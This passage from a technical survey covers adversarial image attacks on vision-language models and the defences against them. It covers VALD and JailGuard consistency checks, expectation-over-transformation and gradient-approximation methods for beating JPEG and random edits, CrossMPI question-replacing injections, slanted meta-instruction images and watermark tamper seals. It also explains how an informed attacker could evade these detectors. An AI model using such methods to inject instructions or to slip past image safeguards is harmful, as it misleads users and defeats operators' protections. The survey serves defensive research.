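Xu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, which Warren He and colleagues had designed to fool the classifier while keeping the score below the threshold. With no limit on pixel changes, it succeeded on 68% of MNIST digits, often by making them unrecognisable. With changes limited to 0.3 per pixel, or about 77 of the 255 steps, it succeeded on 1%. But these digits are almost purely black and white, so rounding every pixel to black or white undoes even large changes. The result is therefore weak evidence about colour photographs, on which Xu and colleagues did not run the attack.

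### How VALD works

Running a vision-language model several times takes more computation than running a classifier several times. The model also answers in sentences, so a detector can't compare the answers by subtracting class probabilities. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) address both problems by testing images in stages and using the most computing time on those that look suspicious.

VALD first makes ten altered copies of the image, using a mix of large crops, randomly masked pixels, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression. The model's vision encoder processes the original and the copies in one batch. VALD then averages the cosine similarity between the original's embedding *z*(*x*) and those of the copies:

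(1/10) Σ sim(*z*(*x*), *z*(*T*ₖ(*x*))) ≥ τ

An image that meets this condition passes as clean, and the model answers the user's question as usual. Kadvil and colleagues choose τ to pass 95% of clean images, so most uploads skip the slower stages.

For the rest, the model describes the original and every copy, producing eleven captions. A small language model turns each caption into a vector, and VALD applies a test that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *JailGuard* (2023). Each caption gets a profile *Q*, which lists its similarity to all the captions, scaled to add up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far two profiles differ:

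*D*(*Q*ᵢ‖*Q*ⱼ) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*k*) ln(*Q*ᵢ(*k*) / *Q*ⱼ(*k*))

It is zero when the profiles are identical. If no pair of captions exceeds a set limit, VALD returns the original caption. This stage clears about another 1% of clean images.

Only the remaining cases go to a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, which receives the eleven captions but not the image. The prompt labels the original upload's caption as possibly the result of an attack and includes an instruction to write a description based on what most captions share. In one test, the original caption described a coconut beauty product, while the copies' captions described a bench in the snow. Gemma described the bench and left out a bird that only a few captions mentioned.

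### Detection and recovery

Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD with three small open models on 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a dataset with human-written captions. They used three attacks, each with a budget of 16/255. MF-ii and MixAttack use the parameters of the vision encoder, while M-Attack is a black-box attack that includes random cropping in its optimisation.

SentenceBERT measured recovery by scoring how close the final caption was in meaning to a human one. Even captions of clean images score only about 0.72, because people and models word things differently.

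| Model | Input | Flagged as an attack (%) | Caption score, no defence | Caption score, VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Clean | 4.0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | MF-ii | 99.8 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| | MixAttack | 99.1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| | M-Attack | 99.5 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Clean | 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| | MF-ii | 99.9 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| | MixAttack | 99.8 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| | M-Attack | 99.7 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
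| Qwen3-VL-4B | Clean | 7.0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | MF-ii | 98.7 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| | MixAttack | 91.2 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| | M-Attack | 95.5 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

VALD performs strongly against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. On LLaVA, it recovers nearly all of the score lost to MF-ii and about 86% of the score lost to M-Attack. FARE, a version of LLaVA whose encoder was trained to resist perturbations, scored between 0.52 and 0.59 under the same attacks and also lost some quality on clean images. The attacks that VALD missed seem to have been mostly harmless, since sending every image through the whole pipeline barely changed the scores. However, these scores are average similarities, so they don't show how many captions were right.

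The false positives matter less here than in a detector that refuses images, because a user whose clean photo is flagged still gets a caption. They would matter more for documents. A blur that leaves a dog recognisable can make the small print on a receipt illegible, so the copies of a clean receipt may disagree, and a vote among them could replace a correct total with a wrong one. Kadvil and colleagues tested only captions of photographs, and thresholds set on MS-COCO flagged more clean images even on another collection of photographs, Flickr8k.

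### What it costs to run

On a workstation graphics card, LLaVA takes 1.8 seconds to caption an image without any defence. VALD's first stage adds 0.1 seconds. An image that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds, including 18 seconds to generate the extra captions. SmoothVLM, an earlier defence that queries the model on altered copies of every image, takes 52.7 seconds per image.

When 5% of the images were attacks, the average was 3.8 seconds, and about 57% of the flagged images were attacks. With no attacks, the published timings imply an average of about 2.9 seconds, or 60% more than an unprotected model. At a 4% false positive rate, a service that receives a million images a day would send about 40,000 harmless ones through the whole pipeline.

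### When every copy agrees

Suppose an attacker wants a model to mistake a dog for a cat, and a detector makes three edited copies of the upload. The edits stop perturbation A from fooling the model in any copy, but perturbation B still works in all three.

| Version | Clean photo | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original upload | Dog | Cat | Cat |
| Cropped copy | Dog | Dog | Cat |
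| Blurred copy | Dog | Dog | Cat |
| JPEG copy | Dog | Dog | Cat |
| Largest divergence | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

The divergences are based on assumed similarities of 1 for two captions that name the same animal and 0.4 for two that don't. A exceeds JailGuard's limit of 0.025 for images, so it raises an alarm, and a majority vote restores the answer "dog". B raises no alarm because the test measures whether the answer is stable, and B's wrong answer is as stable as the correct answer for the clean photograph. A majority vote wouldn't correct B either, since all four votes would be for "cat".

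Attackers can produce images like B by including the expected edits in their optimisation, and one of VALD's experiments comes close to this case. When Kadvil and colleagues used only cropped copies against M-Attack, which prepares for cropping, the caption score was 0.359, compared with 0.360 with no defence. Cropped copies restored the score to 0.716 under MF-ii, which does not prepare for cropping. Blurred copies alone did slightly better than the full mix against all three attacks, but relying on blur would make it easier for attackers to prepare.

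More copies don't always help. Going from two to ten copies raised the score under M-Attack from 0.40 to 0.67, but with twelve it fell to 0.64. Kadvil and colleagues suggest that an error repeated in enough captions no longer looks like an outlier. They saw this with a noisy picture of two motorcycles, where most of the copies' captions mentioned three motorcycles and so did the final caption.

Some threats have this stability from the start. If someone has altered the total on a receipt, every legible copy shows the altered total. Plain printed instructions will often survive a light crop or mild compression, so a model that obeys them on one copy may well obey them on every copy. VALD's evaluation includes neither case.

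### Attackers who know about the copies

Kadvil and colleagues argue that a mix of edits makes VALD more robust to adaptive attacks, and they cite its results against M-Attack. But M-Attack is older than VALD and was designed to withstand only one of VALD's four edits. They did not test VALD against an attack designed to evade it.

The first stage looks like the obvious target, because VALD returns the model's original answer without generating the other captions if the average similarity stays above τ. As with DE-FIVE, an attacker with access to the encoder could optimise for that similarity too, over many random edits at once, and wouldn't need to fool the sentence comparison or Gemma.

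Results for the detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far give some evidence of how much such an attacker might gain. That detector, which lost much of its accuracy against informed attackers, also measures stability under small edits. On CIFAR-10, adding stability to the basic measurements helped more than adding any other group of measurements. It raised the share of attacks caught by 14 percentage points, to 88.3%, at a 5% false positive rate.

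*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) feeds the model's caption to an image generator and compares the resulting picture with the upload, rather than checking whether answers agree across copies. If the model calls a dog a cat, the generator draws a cat, which doesn't match the upload even if the model gives every copy the same wrong caption. This works only if the attack doesn't also fool the encoders that compare the two pictures, so a stronger version of the method chooses the encoders at random and slightly alters their parameters each time.

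### Posterised screenshots and transcribed variants

Chandwaney and Mukherjee, in *Mitigating Visual Prompt Injection via Image Manipulation and Consensus Evaluation*, apply the consistency idea to hidden instructions in screenshots. Their system posterises the screenshot (reduces its colour depth, as in feature squeezing) or turns it pure black and white with a brightness threshold. The model receives the original and altered versions in parallel. If its outputs disagree, the system raises a flag or asks the user.

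This could work against very faint lettering. At 4 bits per channel, text with a brightness of 250 disappears into a white background of 255. But text at 245 darkens to 238, which makes it easier to read, and ordinary black text stays black. If the model can read an instruction in every copy, its answers will agree.

VALD's abstract reports no measurements, and the closest evidence comes from JailGuard. Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard with MiniGPT-4 on 600 harmless images and 400 attack images, half with perturbations and half with written text. Using eight posterised copies, it caught 303 attacks. Only 200 attacks used perturbations, so at least 103 of those caught used written text, which shows that posterising can disrupt some typographic attacks on an older model. It also wrongly flagged about 110 harmless images, or 18%. A mix of rotation, blur and posterising caught 353 attacks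 but raised the false positive rate to about 21%. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold using 70% of the same dataset, so these figures may overstate JailGuard's accuracy. They tested adaptive attacks only on text prompts.

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) provides more direct evidence on written instructions, although its system doesn't use voting. It makes one variant of the image that highlights the regions a vision model responds to most and least, and another that cuts out the foreground. GPT-4o describes both variants in words, and a separate model extracts any text from the image. DefenSee then prompts the protected model to check all of this against the user's request and refuse if it finds harmful intent. Because DefenSee examines what the picture contains, it can flag an instruction that reads the same in every variant.

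On 1,680 harmful requests, each in three image forms, DefenSee cut the average attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 from about 47% to 1.4%. It wrongly refused 12% of harmless requests and increased the average processing time from 5.15 to 6.68 seconds. Much of the protection may come from the prompt, because AdaShield-S, which only adds a fixed defensive prompt, reduced the success rate to 10% on MiniGPT-4 and to 0.5% on a LLaVA model, where DefenSee reached 0.08%. The image analysis seems to have helped more with false alarms on LLaVA, where DefenSee refused 14% of harmless requests and AdaShield-S refused 30%.

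Wang and colleagues used only written text and AI-generated pictures, so their results don't cover pixel perturbations. They also don't report testing any attack designed to get past DefenSee.

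## Perturbations optimised to survive compression and resizing

Detectors such as VALD work because many perturbations lose their effect when software edits the image slightly. Compression and resizing make similar edits during ordinary preprocessing, so an operator might hope that these steps alone will stop most attacks.

*Seeing No Evil* contains figures that seem to support this hope. It describes a jailbreak in which a perturbed image makes the model pay less attention to the part of the prompt that holds its safety instructions. On Qwen-VL, an open model, the attack succeeded with 92% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts. Small edits to the image changed this rate drastically:

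| Edit before the model receives the image | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.01 or 0.02 | 91 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 19 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 6 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6 |
| Shrinking to 90% and enlarging again | 10 |
| Slight blur | 9 |
| Cropping to 90% and enlarging again | 7 |
| Brightness and contrast up by 10% | 85 |
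| Brightness and contrast down by 10% | 16 |

JPEG compression at quality 90, which people rarely notice, stopped nearly all of the attacks. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, which typically shifts a pixel value by about 5 out of 255, stopped almost none. Noise leaves the perturbation in place and adds random variations that probably cancel out when the encoder combines many pixels. Compression, blurring and resizing smooth away fine patterns, including much of the perturbation. The brightness results don't quite fit this explanation, because a slightly darker picture keeps its fine patterns. They suggest that the attack also depends on the exact pixel values for which it was optimised.

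The attack is fragile because the model received the unedited image at every step of the optimisation, so nothing favoured perturbations that would survive JPEG compression. The 6% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who didn't expect compression, and is weak evidence about one who does. It also applies only where something compresses the image. A user attempting a jailbreak can upload a PNG, which loses no detail, at a size that the service accepts without resizing.

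### Optimising for the average edit

An attacker who expects edits can include them in the optimisation. Let *T* be the set of edits that the image may undergo, such as JPEG at several quality settings or resizing by various factors, and let *t* be an edit drawn from this set. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

E[*L*(*f*(*t*(*x* + δ)), *y*∗)], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *f* is the model and *y*∗ is the output the attacker wants. The loss *L* is small when the model's output is close to *y*∗, and E is the average over the edits in *T*. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

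An invented example shows how the average changes the attacker's choice:

| | Loss, unedited | Loss after JPEG | Loss after resizing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Perturbation B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An ordinary attack optimises a perturbation to work best on the unedited image. If the attack instead minimises its average loss over compressed and resized versions of the image, it finds a perturbation that works a little less well on the unedited image but survives those edits.

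The attacker can't try every possible edit, so each step of the optimisation draws a few at random and averages their gradients, which show how to change the pixels to reduce the loss. This also weakens defences that edit each upload at random. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, even an attacker with full access to the model can't know which edit the defender will draw, but may still find one perturbation that works for any of them. To do this, the attacker needs to know the range of edits the defender draws from.

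The method requires one perturbation to meet many conditions within the same pixel budget, which becomes harder as the range of edits widens. Each step also requires a separate run of the model for every sampled edit.

### Getting gradients past a rounding step

JPEG poses an extra problem for the attacker because it rounds numbers. A tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the optimiser no direction to move in.

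*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) provides a general way round this, called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack uses the real rounding step to compute the model's output, but replaces it with a similar smooth function when working backwards from the output to the pixels. The simplest replacement returns its input unchanged, which is nearly what JPEG does. If JPEG rounds a coefficient of 83 to the nearest multiple of 10, the optimiser then keeps pushing the coefficient upwards, and once it passes 85, the real rounding step returns 90 and the change takes effect.

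The gradients are slightly wrong, so the search often takes more steps, but Athalye and colleagues found that it still works. They had much less success when they used the smooth function in both directions, because the optimiser then works with an inaccurate version of the model's input. Against one defence, the attack then failed completely.

Attackers can combine the approximation with averaging over random edits. *A Perturbation Resistant Transformation and Classification System for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how this combination lets existing attacks handle defences that are both random and non-differentiable. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) applies such methods to a pool of 33 edits.

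### JPEG-resistant images

Researchers proposed compression as a defence before these methods became common. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that JPEG often reversed the effect of small perturbations from a simple one-step attack but failed against larger ones, and concluded that compression was not enough on its own. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion. In its experiments on small colour photographs, much of the benefit came from compressing the images at quality 100, the lightest setting. At low quality settings, compression artefacts also seemed to cause misclassifications.

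Also in 2017, Shin and Song produced adversarial images that resisted JPEG compression to some extent, by replacing JPEG's rounding step with a smooth function. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) points out that their method requires the attacker to know the quality setting. According to *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022), an image prepared for quality 50 fails at quality 75.

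Lighter compression can defeat an attack that survives heavier compression. In the usual implementation, the rounding steps at quality 75 are half as large as at quality 50. Suppose the attacker raises a coefficient from 83 to 86. With a step of 10, the original is restored as 80 and the altered one as 90. With a step of 5, both are restored as 85 and the change disappears. An attacker who doesn't know the setting can average over several, but then needs a perturbation that works at all of them.

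Coarse patterns are natural candidates for perturbations that must survive compression and resizing. JPEG uses smaller rounding steps for them than for fine ones, and they also survive resizing. Suppose software halves an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. A fine checkerboard that alternately raises and lowers single pixels by 8 levels averages out to zero. If its squares are 16 pixels wide, the changes keep their full strength.

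Attackers can restrict a perturbation to low frequencies from the start, but *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation* notes that this sometimes weakens it, so it also uses middle frequencies. Optimisation can reach a similar compromise without fixing the frequencies in advance. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) includes JPEG in the optimisation and treats rounding as the identity function on the backward pass, which moves the perturbation's energy into the low and middle frequencies that compression preserves.

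A perturbation optimised to survive JPEG compression has a different spectrum from one that is not, so if a frequency test such as DE-FIVE's has a threshold chosen on fragile attacks, that threshold may not suit robust ones.

### An image that replaces the user's question

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies some of these ideas to multimodal models. Its attack, CrossMPI, changes only the image but makes the model respond as if the user had asked a different question. In one test, the user asks whether any cutlery is visible in a photo. The perturbation makes the model respond as if the user had asked which animal is in the photo and the photo showed a sheep.

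CrossMPI targets the middle layers of the language model, where the model combines the image with the question. The optimisation pushes the internal state of these layers towards the state that the attacker's question and image would produce, and raises the probability of the attacker's answer. It also penalises fine patterns in the perturbation. Each step averages over six versions of the image: the original and copies altered by scaling, rotation, a brightness change, blur and noise, but not JPEG compression.

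Yang and colleagues used photographs from MS-COCO and ImageNet and from TextVQA, a collection of pictures that contain text. The budget was 16/255, but only as an average over the image, since pixels near the main object could change more than those far from it. The following success rates are for MiniGPT-4 with a Llama 2 language model, the model on which they optimised the images:

| Defence | MS-COCO (%) | ImageNet (%) | TextVQA (%) |
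|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random resizing and padding | 13.7 | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| Random rotation by up to 15° | 22.5 | 33.0 | 30.9 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 12.7 | 17.5 | 20.6 |
| Partial views | 52.9 | 71.8 | 55.5 |
| Vote over five masked copies (SmoothVLM) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Simple edits stopped most of the attacks, although CrossMPI was designed to account for scaling and rotation. Between an eighth and a third still got through, which is a lot if the model can take actions on the user's behalf. The partial-view defence queries the model about three cropped copies and includes those answers in a prompt about the full image. The model therefore still receives the complete perturbation, which may explain why this defence helped least. SmoothVLM hides a random 20% of the pixels in each of five copies and takes the majority answer, so the model never receives the full image.

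The figures don't show how well such an attack could survive JPEG compression, because Yang and colleagues didn't include compression among the edits the attack was optimised to withstand. They also didn't test a version without the edited copies, so it is unclear whether the averaging or the penalty on fine patterns explains why some attacks survived.

The sample size is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues report evaluating 500 images from each collection, but the exact rate for resizing on MS-COCO, 13.73%, would then be 68.65 images. That rate matches 14 out of 102, and many of the other rates also fit samples of just over 100. With samples of that size, a rate near 50% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

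It is also hard to judge how visible the changes are to a person, because reported structural similarity scores differ widely for the same perturbation budget. At 16/255, Yang and colleagues report scores of 0.71 to 0.73, whereas *Seeing No Evil* reports 0.990.

### Images that slant the answer

Users can notice a CrossMPI attack when the answer doesn't fit their question, such as when they ask about cutlery and the answer mentions a sheep. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents perturbations that avoid this problem. They carry meta-instructions like those in the tests of DE-FIVE, so the model still answers the question but with the attacker's slant. For example, if a user asks about a falling share price, the model may call the fall an opportunity to buy, or recommend a fraudulent investment.

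To make each image, Zhang and colleagues had a commercial model write questions about the original picture and answer them with the desired slant. They then optimised the perturbation until the target model gave similar answers. The default perturbation budget was 32/255, which is large, and each image took 1 to 3.5 hours on one or two workstation or data-centre GPUs.

Three defences were tested on MiniGPT-4 against perturbations meant to make its answers positive, negative or neutral. Two thirds of the model's answers about clean images were already neutral, so the results for the positive and negative goals are more informative. The table also includes a visible version of the attack, which puts the instruction into a patch on the image and varies the patch's position during optimisation.

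| Image | Defence | Positive answers (%) | Negative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 18 | 16 |
| Perturbed | None | 44 | 33 |
| Perturbed | JPEG | 23 | 10 |
| Perturbed | Random noise | 66 | 32 |
| Perturbed | DiffPure | 23 | 11 |
| With patch | None | 54 | 33 |
| With patch | JPEG | 52 | 26 |
| With patch | Random noise | 55 | 32 |
| With patch | DiffPure | 25 | 18 |

Each column gives the success rate of images made for that goal. JPEG and DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean the picture, returned the inconspicuous attack's success rate to roughly the level of clean images. Zhang and colleagues write that random noise had a similar effect, but their figures contradict this, since the positive attack became more successful with noise and the negative one barely changed. Those figures agree with *Seeing No Evil*, which found that mild noise does little.

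JPEG compression barely weakened the patch, which shows that an image can carry a meta-instruction through compression if the attacker doesn't mind the patch being visible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attackers can get around all three defences by including them in the optimisation. Their experiment supports this for JPEG but not for DiffPure, which also removed most of the patch's effect. They left open whether an attack can be both inconspicuous and robust.

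### Perturbations that protect a photo

Some people perturb images to protect privacy rather than to cause harm. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ImageProtector, a tool for sharing photos online without letting strangers use a model to work out who is in them or where they were taken. It adds a perturbation of at most 8/255 that makes the model refuse to answer, for example with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

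The owner usually can't predict what a stranger will ask, so ImageProtector optimises the perturbation over a set of sample questions, much as an attacker averages over image edits. With 50 general questions, six open models refused an average of 86% of real questions about the protected images, compared with 95% when the owner knew the exact question in advance. Protecting an image against one model took about 46 minutes on a graphics card with the general questions and 10 minutes with a known one.

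*MetaCloak-JPEG* perturbs photos of people to protect them against DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator to produce new pictures of a particular person. The perturbation has to survive JPEG compression because websites compress the photos people post.

An image check that looks for disturbed pixels can't distinguish ImageProtector's protective perturbations from hostile ones, because ImageProtector is technically a visual prompt injection. If a strict filter rejects a protected photo that a stranger wants to analyse, the owner gets roughly what they wanted, but the filter will also reject the photo when the owner asks an assistant to caption it. A service that cleans the image instead would answer both the owner and the stranger. The right outcome depends on who is asking and why, which can't be determined from the pixels.

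### What it costs to remove a perturbation

Shao and colleagues also measured what it takes to defeat ImageProtector, which gives some idea of how much a defender would pay to remove a hostile perturbation. They used LLaVA-1.5 and tested its accuracy on ordinary questions about unperturbed photos:

| Countermeasure | Refusals caused by ImageProtector | Accuracy on clean images | Extra running time |
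|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly about 90% or more | 92% | None |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.02 | Almost none | About 80% | Not reported |
| DiffPure, one step | Below 20% | 82% | 8.0% |
| DiffPure, two steps | Almost none | 78% | 13.1% |

They also tried adversarial training, fine-tuning the model on perturbed images. After three rounds it still refused about 60% of the time, and its accuracy had fallen considerably.

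Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 nearly eliminated ImageProtector's effect but left the attack in *Seeing No Evil* at 91%. Perturbation size may partly explain this, since ImageProtector stays within 8/255 while *Seeing No Evil* uses 16/255 by default. A defender who doesn't know the perturbation size would have to add enough noise to counter the larger one and accept a greater loss of accuracy.

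This loss affects every user, because the service has to treat every image. If a service answers one question about each of a million images a day, a fall in accuracy from 92% to 80% means 120,000 more wrong answers a day, however few attacks there are. Newer models may cope better with noise than LLaVA-1.5, which Shao and colleagues ran on images of only 224 by 224 pixels. VALD avoids most of this damage because the model answers from the original image if that image passes the check.

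DiffPure purifies an image by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The generator replaces the lost detail with detail typical of its training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method therefore relies on images resembling that data and may need retraining for others. This would be a serious drawback for receipts and forms, where the generator could replace a correct digit with a plausible but wrong one, but neither they nor Shao and colleagues tested DiffPure on such documents.

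In *Seeing No Evil*, JPEG compression at quality 50 stopped no more attacks than at quality 90. Heavier compression would help more against an attacker who had prepared for light compression, but it also makes small print harder to read. Yang and colleagues don't report how JPEG or their other defences affect answers about ordinary images.

A defender can randomly choose a new crop, size or quality setting for each upload and keep the choice secret. An attacker who knows or can easily guess the range of edits can still optimise for the average, but has to find a perturbation that works across that range. Randomness also gives the attacker another chance with every upload. If an image had a 14% chance of surviving each random edit, independently of the others, at least one of ten uploads would succeed in about 78% of cases. This helps a user trying to jailbreak the model, who can upload repeatedly,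 more than it helps a stranger whose image the victim's assistant reads once.

The vote over masked copies did best against CrossMPI, but the tests of VALD showed that it takes many times longer than answering once. CrossMPI also wasn't optimised to survive masking, so its near-total failure doesn't show how well the vote would work against an attack that was.

### How far the results carry over to closed models

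Most of these success rates come from attackers who could compute gradients on the model they attacked. Rates on other models are lower and much less predictable. When Shao and colleagues optimised ImageProtector for LLaVA-1.5 alone, the refusal rate on test questions was 90% for that model, 3% for Qwen-VL-Chat, and zero for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Optimising for all four at once produced rates between 60% and 80%, though this test used only ten images.

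Similar models share more weaknesses. With photos from MS-COCO, CrossMPI images made on the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 succeeded about 90% of the time on the version built on Vicuna, a related language model. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate was 13% to 29% even with the best source model. *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models that match pictures with captions. Its attack, which also changes a word in the caption, succeeded almost every time on the model used to create it, but between about 29% and 98% of the time on others.

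Chen, Zou and colleagues improved these rates by optimising over resized copies of the image and copies with shuffled and rotated blocks. The technique that helps a perturbation survive preprocessing can therefore also help it work on an unfamiliar model. In both cases, the attacker wants a perturbation that doesn't depend on the details of one system.

Evidence on closed commercial models is limited. Zhang and colleagues tested images made using MiniGPT-4 on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and negative ones rose from 5% to 6%, so the attack essentially failed at both goals. It had an effect only for the neutral goal, where neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unknown preprocessing or a different image encoder could be responsible.

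*Seeing No Evil* reports more success with images made on Qwen-VL at a budget of 32/255, but it gives two sets of figures:

| Closed model | Success rate in the main text (%) | Average in the appendix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.0 | 17.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.6 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8 | 34.8 |

The appendix figures are the safer ones to use, because they match the results it lists for the individual benchmarks.

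Perturbations can also work on closed models. The attack by Zhao and colleagues often succeeded on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, although the answer only had to describe the attacker's picture to count as a success. CrossMPI and the self-interpreting images are meant to change the task or the tone of the answer, which is harder. Yang and colleagues tested CrossMPI only on open models, and the closed models in the other two studies are all from 2024.

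## A secret watermark as a tamper seal: the Waterloo scheme

The detectors described so far have no access to the original image, so they must infer from the received image alone whether someone has altered its pixels. The task is easier if a trusted camera or server has hidden a secret pattern in the image beforehand, because the detector can then check whether the pattern is intact. Sun and Yang (2021) developed such a tamper seal at the University of Waterloo, described in *A Watermarking-Based Framework for Protecting Deep Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*.

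The Waterloo scheme was designed for image classifiers and tested only on them. Its detector doesn't use the classifier, so an operator could put the same check in front of a multimodal model. The watermark is semi-fragile, meaning that it should survive JPEG recompression at quality 50 or higher but break when an attacker perturbs the image.

### Writing bits into JPEG coefficients

Sun and Yang first measured where an ordinary attack makes its changes. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple one-step attack, with a budget of 8/255, and examined the DCT coefficients of 100,000 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. In the luminance (brightness) channel, most of the change was in the 16 lowest-frequency coefficients, so they put the watermark there.

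In each block, the encoder uses a secret key to pick 5 of these 16 coefficients. Four carry one bit each and the fifth serves as a reference. To write a bit, the encoder divides the coefficient by the JPEG step for quality 50, rounds the result to a whole number and sets that number's last binary digit. Suppose the step is 10 and the coefficient is 83. Dividing gives 8.3, which rounds to 8, or 1000 in binary. If the last digit should be 1, the encoder changes the 8 to 9 and stores 9 × 10 = 90.

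The detector divides by 10 again, rounds and reads the last digit. If an attacker adds 6, the detector finds 96, which rounds to 10 and ends in 0, so the bit flips. If the attacker adds 20, the detector finds 110, which gives 11 and still ends in 1. A single bit can survive a large change by luck, but a perturbation that disturbs coefficients all over the image will flip many bits. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 blocks and carries 3,136 bits. The detector rejects an image if more than 1% of its bits are wrong, so it tolerates up to 31 wrong bits.

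The last digit isn't the watermark bit itself. The encoder first combines that bit with one taken from the reference coefficient:

stored digit = watermark bit XOR reference bit

XOR gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Another secret bit determines whether the reference bit is the second-last or third-last binary digit of the rounded reference coefficient. An attacker who reads the stored digits therefore can't tell what the watermark bits are. If a perturbation flips the reference bit, all four watermark bits in the block come out wrong.

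Marking an ImageNet photograph took about 0.3 seconds. The marks lowered the accuracy of three classifiers by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, which suggests that the marks themselves do little damage.

### Surviving recompression

The watermark survives compression because the stored values are multiples of a coarse step. If someone saves the image again with a finer step of 7, the 90 becomes 13 × 7 = 91, which the detector rounds back to 9. Rounding to a step of *q* moves a value by at most *q*/2, so if *q* is smaller than 10, the value moves by less than 5 and the detector recovers the same number. Lin and Chang had already used this property to authenticate JPEG images in 2000.

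Sun and Yang describe the false positive rate as "guaranteed" to be zero, but this applies only to marked images that nobody has altered or recompressed. Changes from repeated compression can add up. For example, recompressing with a step of 9 changes a stored 50 to 54, which the detector still reads as 5. A second recompression with a step of 8 changes the 54 to 56, which the detector reads as 6, and the bit flips.

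Sun and Yang recompressed marked images several times, each time at a random quality between 50 and 100:

| Recompressions | Average share of wrong bits (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.8 |

By the third recompression, the average is above the 1% limit. After two, it is close enough to the limit that the detector probably rejects some harmless images, but Sun and Yang don't report how many. A photo that passes through a messaging app, a website and an editing program before it reaches a model could easily be recompressed three times.

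### What the detector caught

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet50V2 classifier recognised correctly before and after watermarking. The attacks had full access to the classifier. Besides FGSM, Sun and Yang used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the same kind of step many times, and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

They tested three versions of each attack. The basic version ignored the watermark and the effects of compression. Another used Shin and Song's smooth approximation of JPEG to make the perturbation survive compression. The last version preserved every binary digit that the detector might read. In the table, a "harmful miss" is an attacked image that the detector accepts and that changes the classification:

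| Attack | Basic: rejected / harmful misses (%) | JPEG-resistant: rejected / harmful misses (%) | Digit-preserving: rejected / harmful misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 99.7 / 0.2 | 99.8 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 1.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 34.1 / 4.7 | 38.4 / 25.3 | 0 / 0 |

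(Sun and Yang define the detection rate as the share of attacked images that the detector accepts, but their results make sense only as the share it rejects.)

The seal stopped nearly all FGSM and PGD attacks, but it was much weaker against Carlini–Wagner, whose very small changes often leave a coefficient within the same rounding interval. The 1% limit also allows some changes that cross into the next interval. If an attack moves one of the 16 rounded coefficients by one step in a tenth of the blocks of a 224-by-224 image, each change has a 4 in 16 chance of hitting a coefficient that carries a bit and a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the reference. On average, this produces about 27 wrong bits, which is below the limit.

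The basic Carlini–Wagner attack passed the detector 66% of the time but did harm in only 4.7% of cases. Sun and Yang attribute much of this gap to the attacker having to save the image as a JPEG, which destroyed many of the perturbations. Compression therefore provided more of the protection than the watermark did. A JPEG-resistant version of the attack removed this protection without taking the watermark into account, and about two fifths of the images that passed the detector changed the classification.

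With a stricter limit of 0.25% wrong bits, the detector rejected 85.1% of the JPEG-resistant Carlini–Wagner images, and harmful misses fell to 5.8%. But at that limit the watermark reliably survives only one recompression, so an operator would have to control almost everything that happens to an image between the camera and the model.

### Why preserving the digits weakened the attack

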